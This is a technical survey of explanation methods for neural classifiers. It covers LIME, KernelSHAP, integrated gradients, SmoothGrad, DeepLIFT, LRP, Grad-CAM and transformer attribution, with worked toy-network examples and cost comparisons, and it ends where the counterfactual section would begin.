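# Gradient-based attribution and counterfactual explanations compared with SHAP and LIME for neural classifiers

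## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what an explanation should achieve

SHAP and LIME explain individual decisions of a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, scans or loan applications into classes. Both are perturbation-based, meaning that they alter the input many times and record how the classifier's output changes. They need no access to the classifier's internals. From the recorded changes, they compute an attribution, a list with one number for each input feature, giving that feature's contribution to the output. For an image, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap, or saliency map.

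Neural networks allow two other approaches. Gradient-based attribution, prominently integrated gradients, computes importance from the derivatives of the network's output. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the network classifies differently. Whether either approach improves on SHAP and LIME depends on whether its explanations accurately reflect the network and whether they help the people who receive them. People easily confuse these two criteria.

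### Why a network's weights do not explain its decisions

A neural classifier outputs a number for each class, called the classifier score. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, or, when there is a single score, the decision depends on whether it passes a threshold. The network computes scores in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million of these weights.

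Size is only part of the difficulty. Take a network with two inputs and a single hidden unit:

score = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

This equals min(x1, x2), the smaller of the two inputs. If x1 is larger, the ReLU outputs x1 − x2, and subtracting that from x1 leaves x2; otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and x1 remains. Suppose the network accepts an application when the score is at least 2. The application (1, 3) scores 1, so the network rejects it.

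The weights alone don't show how an input affects the score, because a weight's effect depends on which units are active, and that depends on the input. Here x2 enters the hidden unit with weight −1, and the unit enters the score with weight −1, so x2 raises the score one for one when the unit is active. At (1, 3), the unit receives −2 and outputs zero, so raising x2 even to 300 would have no effect.

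### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way around this. Their premise was that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to linear around one particular input, and that people can read a short linear model. For images the procedure has five steps, which Lindl, Chaves and Garreau set out in *Inpainting Insights* (2026):

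1. Divide the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make altered copies of the image by switching a random selection of superpixels off in each. By default, "off" means painting the patch in its own average colour.
3. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that a copy with few patches missing counts for more.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score.
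5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are on and which are off. Its coefficients are the attribution.

The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the classifier's score, g the linear model's prediction and π the weight. For text, the same procedure switches words on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of features in the linear model, arguing that nobody can take in hundreds of coefficients. In one of their examples, Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". The patches with the largest coefficients lay on the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

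### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. For a classifier, the features are the players and the score is the payoff.

Start with every feature absent and add them one at a time, noting how much the score changes as each arrives. The change depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. With M features, and v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present, the value of feature i is

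φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change that i brings when it joins S. The first, as Sarpong and Commey explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is the probability that in a random order exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the score with all features present and the score with none, a property known as completeness.

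However, a network requires a number for every input, so a feature can't be left out. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the features in S, and in practice they approximate it by filling in the other features as if all features were independent. The simplest version takes the missing values from a single baseline, a reference input such as a black image that represents the absence of information.

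The formula also requires the score for every subset of features, of which there are 2^M. KernelSHAP avoids computing them all. It is LIME's regression with a different weight for each on/off pattern:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of features switched on and C(M, |z|) is the number of patterns with that many on. LIME's weights shrink steadily as more features are switched off. KernelSHAP's weights are large when few or nearly all features are on, and small in between. With ten features, a pattern with one or nine features on has weight 0.1, and a pattern with five on has weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the patterns with everything on or everything off, which forces the linear model to match the score exactly at the input and at the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values when it uses these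 weights and includes every pattern. Users run it on a sample of patterns and get an estimate.

### Both methods on the small network

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function min(x1, x2) as an example, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). This example needs only four queries.

| Features present | Input to the network | Score |
|---|---|---|
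| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 only | (0, 3) | 0 |
| both | (1, 3) | 1 |

The features x1 and x2 can be added in either order. The first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature's average contribution is 0.5. KernelSHAP gets the same values by regression. Its two constraints fix the sum of the coefficients at 1, and the two middle patterns, which both have score 0, constrain the two coefficients equally, so each coefficient is 0.5.

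LIME with on/off switching and equal weights for the four rows also gives (0.5, 0.5), but its linear model has an intercept of −0.25, so it predicts 0.75 where the network outputs 1. If proximity weighting halves a row's weight for each feature that is off, both coefficients rise to about 0.67, and their sum exceeds the score they are supposed to divide between the features. Lundberg and Lee had this sort of behaviour in mind when they objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb.

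LIME can also sample real-valued inputs close to (1, 3) instead of switching features off. In that neighbourhood x1 is always the smaller number, so the score equals x1 and a linear model with coefficients (1, 0) fits it exactly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that when the samples come from a normal distribution centred on the input, LIME's expected result equals the average slope of the score over those samples. For min(x1, x2) the slope is (1, 0) wherever x1 is smaller and (0, 1) wherever x2 is, so the attribution depends on the share of samples in each region. It is (0.998, 0.002) with a standard deviation of 0.5 and (0.76, 0.24) with a standard deviation of 2, and it approaches (0.5, 0.5) as the neighbourhood widens further.

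All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The equal shares (0.5, 0.5) reflect that raising the score from 0 to 1 takes both features, while (1, 0) reflects that only x1 matters near the actual input. Integrated gradients also gives all the credit to x1, but Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented that method, called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME, KernelSHAP and several gradient-based methods all fit a simple model to the network, but differ in the neighbourhood they fit it on and in how they measure the error. They also prove that an explanation accurate on one neighbourhood must fail on some other, unless the network is itself as simple as the explanation. If a user doesn't choose a neighbourhood, the software's default settings therefore determine whether the result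 is (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0).

### Complaints from practice

**Computation.** LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images for one explanation, according to Lindl and colleagues. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining each prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes. Hardware has become much faster since then, but an explanation still takes on the order of a thousand times as much computation as the prediction it explains. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most inputs, since even twenty features have about a million subsets. Sampling orders of arrival does not help much if the features are single pixels, because one order for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 queries, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out.

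**Variation between runs.** The altered inputs are random, so a second run on the same image can give a different attribution. *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing LIME's samples more economically, describes this as the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the runs agree, but only by repeating the same draw. KernelSHAP has sampling error too, and it may be large. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a critique of Shapley-based explanation, cites experiments with almost no correlation between the SHAP software's estimates and exactly computed values. Those experiments relied on special families of classifiers for which exact computation is feasible, so they do not settle how large the error is for image networks. (The article's main argument is that even exact values can mislead, which is a matter for proof.)

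**Grouping of features.** In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied how LIME divided images into regions while keeping the network and LIME's other settings fixed. They used a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents and tested it on invoices, budgets and forms. The rankings of regions from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.43 with Quickshift, LIME's default superpixel algorithm, and 0.98 with a four-by-four grid.

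Stability alone is weak evidence for a segmentation, since a crude grid has few regions to rank. Telnoff and colleagues therefore also masked regions in order of importance to measure how fast the score fell, then did the reverse, restoring regions to a masked page. The stable grid did slightly worse than Quickshift on the masking test. Boxes drawn around the printed text did well on every measure, with a correlation of 0.93, the fastest fall in score, and an area under the restoration curve of 0.76, against 0.08 for Quickshift. The boxes also revealed a known shortcut in this dataset, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. The network relies on identification codes printed on the pages, and superpixels often hid this. Because the codes are text, the text boxes had some advantage here. LIME's linear model still accounted for only 22% to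 57% of the variation in the score, depending on the segmentation.

Some behaviour cannot be explained by any grouping of pixels into patches. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the label, so removing patches cannot reveal the reason. LIME's explanations also depend on its other settings. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME for tabular data, showed that changing a single parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, even when the model is linear and the correct explanation is obvious.

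**Off-distribution inputs.** A photograph with flat-coloured patches is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output for it may mean little. Both methods compute their attributions from such outputs. The small network has the same problem if x1 and x2 are always nearly equal in real applications, because the equal Shapley shares depend on the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 3), which would never occur.

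Lindl and colleagues measured how unrealistic the altered images are by comparing a network's internal activations on altered and real photographs (the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is closer). Average-colour patches scored 30.5, while patches filled in by LaMa, a generative model that paints plausible content into gaps, scored 6.7. In one photograph of a band-aid, chosen to show the failure, the band-aid ranked first when LaMa filled the patches but not with any of eight ways of colouring them. LaMa sometimes painted the hidden object back in from slivers left at the edge of a patch. Widening the patches by a few pixels prevented this in the examples shown.

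LIME and KernelSHAP explanations can also be manipulated because both methods query the model on off-distribution inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on these inputs, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output. Some authors call such an explanation "correct" or say it has "high fidelity". Faithfulness concerns only the explanation and the model. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation highlights the snow, even though snow is a poor reason to classify an animal as a wolf.

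An explanation is useful if it helps a person do a task better, such as catching the model's errors or choosing the better of two models. The test is how well people perform the task, not whether they like the explanation or feel that they understand.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness and usefulness separately. For faithfulness, they trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any decision, so they knew which words an explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. For usefulness, they trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Without explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned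 snow. The change is large, but the students were seeing the same pictures for a second time, and no comparison group got a second look without explanations.

A faithful explanation can still be useless. The complete list of a network's weights describes the network perfectly but is useless to almost everyone, and Lundberg and Lee give this as their reason for using a separate, simpler explanation model. A short explanation can also fail to help. The applicant at (1, 3) who receives the attribution (0.5, 0.5) has a correct division of credit, but might reasonably try to improve x2, which will never get the application accepted. A counterfactual explanation would tell the applicant that raising x1 to 2 would get it accepted.

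An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the classifier. A program could outline suspicious areas on an X-ray without consulting the classifier whose decision it supposedly explains. The outlines may well help doctors make better diagnoses, but doctors would learn nothing about the classifier from them. If the classifier relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the film, the outlines would hide that.

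Forward simulation is a test that depends on both properties. People see explanations and then predict the model's output for the same input or a new one. Someone who knows that the small network gave (1, 3) a score of 1, with attribution (0.5, 0.5), will probably expect a higher score for (1, 4), but the score stays at 1. Someone given the attribution (1, 0) instead will get that case right but will predict 4 for the input (4, 3), where the score is 3. A wrong prediction can come from an unfaithful explanation or from a faithful one that the person misread, and the error rate alone does not show which is the cause.

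## How gradient-based attribution works

Software for training a neural network computes the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gradient-based attribution computes derivatives in the same way on a trained network, but differentiates the classifier's score with respect to the input.

### The gradient, and gradient times input

The gradient of a score f at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. Backpropagation computes all of them in two passes. The forward pass calculates the score and stores the output of every unit. The backward pass works back from the score to the input, multiplying by the weights along each path and summing over the paths that connect each feature to the score. A ReLU passes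 the backward signal only if it was active in the forward pass. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and one backward pass gives the derivative for every one of them.

The small network from earlier computes score = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3) the hidden unit is inactive, so the gradient is (1, 0). A small increase in x1 raises the score by the same amount, and a small change in x2 has no effect. If x1 rises past 3 while x2 stays at 3, the unit becomes active and the gradient switches to (0, 1).

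Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature gives gradient times input. The idea comes from linear models, where the score is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ. The derivatives are the weights wᵢ, so the products are the terms themselves and add up to the score exactly. In a nonlinear network, the products may not add up to the score. The multiplication also gives zero attribution to any pixel encoded as 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the heatmap can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

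Drawing the derivatives as a heatmap involves further choices. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer heatmaps for everyday photographs by ignoring the signs of the derivatives, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. They also capped the largest values at about the 99th percentile, since otherwise a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

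### Saturation

Consider a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only feature that could have raised the score. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to argue that the gradient is unsuitable as an attribution. The gradient is correct, since small changes around x = 2 have no effect, but it does not account for the score's rise from 0 to 1.

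Methods that remove one feature at a time can also fail because of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so each appears irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this by also counting what each input adds when the other is absent, which gives each input 0.5.

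Gradient times input can also jump at a threshold where the output barely changes. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), the attribution is 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by collecting derivatives along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x, instead of only at the end. It moves all features together in a straight line, averages the derivative for each feature over that line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

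IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the saturated example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

The attribution equals the rise in the score, and this is true in general. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score along the line, so that g(0) is the score at the baseline and g(1) the score at the input. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

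g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the IG attributions, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness. The derivative of a ReLU network jumps at kinks, but a line normally crosses these at isolated points, which do not affect the integral.

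In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 5 in the saturated example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The derivative is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. A user can detect the error without knowing the true integral, because the attributions should add up to the difference between the network's scores for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The check covers only the arithmetic, so attributions that divided the difference equally among all pixels would also pass.

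For min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the line consists of the points (α, 3α). The first number is smaller along the whole line, so the gradient is (1, 0) and IG gives (1 × 1, 3 × 0) = (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) because they also depend on the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 3), which are not on the line.

Attributions have the same unit as the score, so users can add them up over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. Text needs an extra step because the score can't be differentiated with respect to a word. Networks turn each word into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. IG attributes the score to the entries of this vector, and the word's attribution is the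 sum of the entries' attributions.

### Choosing the baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that IG multiplies a feature's distance from the baseline by its accumulated gradient. A feature that already has its baseline value therefore gets zero attribution, whatever its gradient. Suppose the baseline for the small network is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0). The line to (1, 3) now consists of the points (1, 3α). The score rises with x2 until x2 reaches 1, a third of the way along, so x2 gets 3 × 1/3 = 1 and x1 gets 0. The attribution has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), although the network, the input and the score at the baseline are the same.

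With a black baseline, integrated gradients (IG) gives little credit to dark pixels. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call this baseline blindness. One of their examples is a photograph of a dark ski mask, where IG gives the mask little credit. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image, or an all-zero embedding for text. They warned that a near-zero score is not enough, because someone can alter a photograph imperceptibly so that it scores zero for a given class, and the attributions would then partly reflect the alteration. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the score criterion and argues that any image can serve as the baseline, as long as the user reads the result as an explanation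 of the difference between that image and the input. This is consistent with the mathematics, since completeness holds for every baseline. A heatmap shown without its baseline therefore leaves out part of the explanation.

Sometimes the task suggests a baseline. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a tumour prediction using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. An all-zero vector might carry an unintended meaning for that network, and the dataset average leans towards the more common class. Everyday photographs have no obvious baseline, and people have tried blurred copies, random pixels and average colours. The choice has a large effect. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), replacing an all-zero image with a blurred copy raised IG's result from 0.156 to 0.304 on a test that removes and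 restores pixels.

Other researchers have changed the path. The straight line from a black image passes through unnaturally dim photographs, which are off-distribution, though less strange than LIME's patchwork images. Guided IG adapts the path to the gradients along it, and Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. Several recent methods use image generators to produce more realistic intermediate images. However, if the two endpoints stay fixed, the attributions have the same total, so a different path can only move credit between features. If each feature affects the score independently of the others, changing the path doesn't change the attributions.

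Most of these generator-based methods changed the baseline as well as the path, so Kavak and Wachinger tested the two separately. They replaced the curved paths of two image generators with straight lines between the same endpoints. For a diffusion model, the straight lines did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the second generator, whose paths were already straighter, they did better in 10 and worse in 13. A random-noise baseline with a straight line and no generator matched or beat both generators on most measures. The baseline therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement that earlier papers credited to realistic paths.

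### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

Heatmaps of plain gradients look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues traced this to derivatives that fluctuate with tiny changes in the input. When they gradually changed one photograph into another that people cannot distinguish from it, the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably, although the network classified every image correctly.

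Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

They recommended noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye on 200 images, so the experiment showed that the maps look cleaner but not that they are more faithful.

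Agarwal and colleagues showed that SmoothGrad gives, on average, the same attributions as LIME with normally distributed samples. Sarpong and Commey add that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the score function. This is no longer true if the software drops the gradients' signs before averaging, as it often does for images.

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but computes the variance of each derivative instead of its average, so it highlights features whose influence is unstable. For the small network at (1, 3), with noise of standard deviation 2, the derivative for x1 is 1 in 76% of samples and 0 in the rest, while the derivative for x2 is 0 in 76% and 1 in the rest. Both variances are 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18, so VarGrad gives both features the same score even though x1 affects the output more often.

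Training the network differently can also reduce the noise. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed for a one-layer model that the curvature of the score function and the size of the weights limit the instability of the gradient. When they trained networks on adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause errors), the heatmaps concentrated on fewer pixels, but accuracy on ordinary photographs in one dataset fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. Because these heatmaps explain the new network, they do not help anyone who needs to explain the old one.

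### Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Another group of methods keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for it.

Guided backpropagation passes the backward signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active, as with the ordinary gradient, and the signal is also positive. This gives sharp images, but it discards evidence that lowers the score. At (3, 1) the small network's hidden unit is active, and the signal reaching it is −1 because the network subtracts the unit's output. The ordinary gradient combines this with the direct route from x1 and gets (0, 1). Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gets (1, 0), so it credits x1, which has no effect on the score there. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers also barely changes the maps that guided backpropagation produces.

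DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces derivatives with differences from a reference input, which serves as the baseline. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's output differs. For a ReLU, the multiplier is the difference in output divided by the difference in input. In the saturated example with reference 0, the unit's input 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the derivative is 0. Multiplying 0.5 by the two weights of −1 and by the change of 2 in x gives 1, the correct total, without the many steps of IG.

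This version of the method, the Rescale rule, gives (1, 0) for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3). Shrikumar and colleagues considered that misleading because both inputs are relevant to a minimum. Their RevealCancel rule gives (0.5, 0.5). It separates the positive and negative influences on each unit and averages over the two orders in which they can be added, which is a small Shapley calculation inside each unit. The two rules therefore disagree in the same way as IG and SHAP, even though they are settings of a single method. A drawback of working with differences is that two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions if their internal layouts differ.

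Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score itself and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, each unit j in the lower layer receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (aⱼwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwᵢₖ) × Rᵢ

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j, wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit i, and Rᵢ is the relevance that unit i has already received. The shares a unit passes back add up to its relevance, so the total stays equal to the score, except for what goes to bias terms, the constants that many units add to their sums. At (3, 1), the score of 1 is the sum of 3 from x1 directly and −2 from the hidden unit. The hidden unit's input is 3 − 1 = 2, so its relevance of −2 divides into −3 for x1 and +1 for x2. The total is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Large shares that cancel like this make the maps noisy.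 A common variant, the gamma rule, dampens these shares by giving extra weight to positive contributions.

Sarpong and Commey report that basic LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports the same for IG with an all-zero baseline. The methods agree on the small network, which has no bias terms, but not on the saturated network, which has two.

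| Method (baseline or reference of zero) | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | min(x1, x2) at (3, 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Basic LRP | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
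| KernelSHAP | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM traces the score back to the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than to the pixels. That layer outputs many small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of seven by seven cells. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the score with respect to every cell, averages the derivatives over each map to get that map's weight, and takes the weighted sum of the maps. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The result is a smooth patch of colour over a region, which people find easier to read than scattered pixels, but it cannot show detail finer than a cell, and its values do not add up to the score.

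The averaging can also hide evidence. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with value 2, and the derivatives are +3 and −1. The average is 1, so both cells get 2 × 1 = 2 and look equally helpful. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell instead, which gives 6 and −2 and shows that the second cell lowers the score. Score-CAM avoids derivatives by using each feature map as a mask on the photograph and recording the score, which takes one forward pass per map.

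### GradientSHAP

If no single baseline is satisfactory, one can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed this under the name expected gradients, and SHAP software offers it as GradientSHAP. Each draw picks a random baseline, usually an example from the training data, and a random point on the line from there to the input. It computes one gradient at that point and multiplies it by the distance from the baseline. The attribution is the average over all draws:

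GradientSHAPᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

A dark pixel now gets credit whenever the baseline is lighter there. The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score over the baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, notes that with only one baseline it reduces to a random estimate of IG. If half of the small network's baselines are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), the attributions are the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (0.5, 0.5).

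GradientSHAP fills in absent features from background data, as SHAP does, but computes attributions from gradients. Despite its name, it is guaranteed to estimate the same values as KernelSHAP only when each feature affects the score independently. For the small network with the single baseline (0, 0), GradientSHAP gives (1, 0) and KernelSHAP gives (0.5, 0.5), regardless of how many samples either uses.

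Researchers still disagree about the baselines. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that baselines more relevant to a given input should count for more. Kavak and Wachinger used no data for their baselines and averaged IG over 16 images of random noise. This approach ranked first among 15 methods on seven of their nine measures.

### Transformers

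Many image classifiers and nearly all language models are now transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. For each token, an attention layer computes input-dependent weights over the other tokens and takes a weighted sum of their values, which are vectors derived from those tokens. Normalisation steps between these layers rescale each token to a standard size.

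The plain gradient, IG, SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP run on transformers unchanged, because they only need derivatives. Gradient-based attributions can still be unstable, however. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), VarGrad's instability score was 0.86 on one transformer and 73.5 on another, mostly because of a few images with extreme gradients.

Relevance propagation needs new rules. Its basic rule assumes fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Normalisation causes a subtler failure. Its output h stays the same if all its inputs are multiplied by a constant c, so h(cx) = h(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

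Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂h/∂xᵢ = 0

The left-hand side is the sum of gradient times input, so the relevance passing through such a layer adds up to zero. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in five transformers that shrink the image in stages, where relevance either vanished deep in the network or grew several times over. The problem was not visible in the heatmaps, which still highlighted the right object, because a map can have a brightest spot even when its values sum to zero.

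The usual fix is to treat the divisor in normalisation as a constant. For attention, there are two competing rules. One holds the attention weights constant and sends all relevance through the values. The other, used in AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the calculation of the weights, using a linear approximation. Nishankar and colleagues found that the constant-weight rule preserved 82% of the relevance and the linear approximation 29%, but that the approximation located objects better on a standard vision transformer. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the constant-weight rule located objects better than ordinary gradients through attention. However, explanations that hold the weights constant leave out how the network computed them.

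Writing rules for each new architecture is laborious, and it is easy to miss parts of the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the blocks between the attention layers. Recent work therefore defines rules for basic operations. Nishankar and colleagues' HiLRP sorts every step of a vision transformer into one of four types: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisation, and rearrangement. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules directly to the operations that the software records for computing derivatives.

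Grad-CAM depends on a final grid of features, which not every transformer has. On EfficientViT, which uses a simplified form of attention, Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the object less often than a random point would. Su and Luo (2026) adapted the idea in *What Helps—and What Hurts* by combining attention weights, values and gradients from the last two-thirds of the layers. Their method also keeps negative values, which Grad-CAM discards. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it marks the elephant as evidence for the class "elephant" and the zebra as evidence against it.

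### Cost and access

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient costs about as much as three predictions.

| Method | Network passes for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP, Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward (input and reference), 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | about 50 forward, 50 backward |
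| Integrated gradients | 20–300 forward, 20–300 backward |
| GradientSHAP | 1 forward and 1 backward per draw |
| LIME | about 1,000 forward |
| KernelSHAP | 1 forward per sampled pattern and baseline; 2^M patterns for exact values |

Methods that need only one backward pass use hundreds of times less compute than LIME. IG has a smaller advantage. With 100 steps, it uses about as much compute as 300 predictions, a third of LIME's total, and with 300 steps it uses about as much as LIME. Kavak and Wachinger's noise-averaged IG uses 16 baselines with 100 steps each, or 1,600 gradients, which takes several times more compute than LIME. For this compute, gradient methods give a score for every pixel, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP are practical only because they group pixels into patches. Gradient methods also need more memory, because the backward pass reuses the stored outputs of all layers.

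Lack of access to the network limits gradient-based attribution more than computation does. A prediction-only interface returns scores or just a label, not derivatives. A user could estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels would take more than 150,000 queries. Sampling takes fewer queries, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that LIME with normally distributed noise approximates SmoothGrad from scores alone. IG, DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM in their standard form require the network itself, so in practice only its developers, auditors with full access, and anyone using a model with published weights can use them.

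## How counterfactual explanations are found

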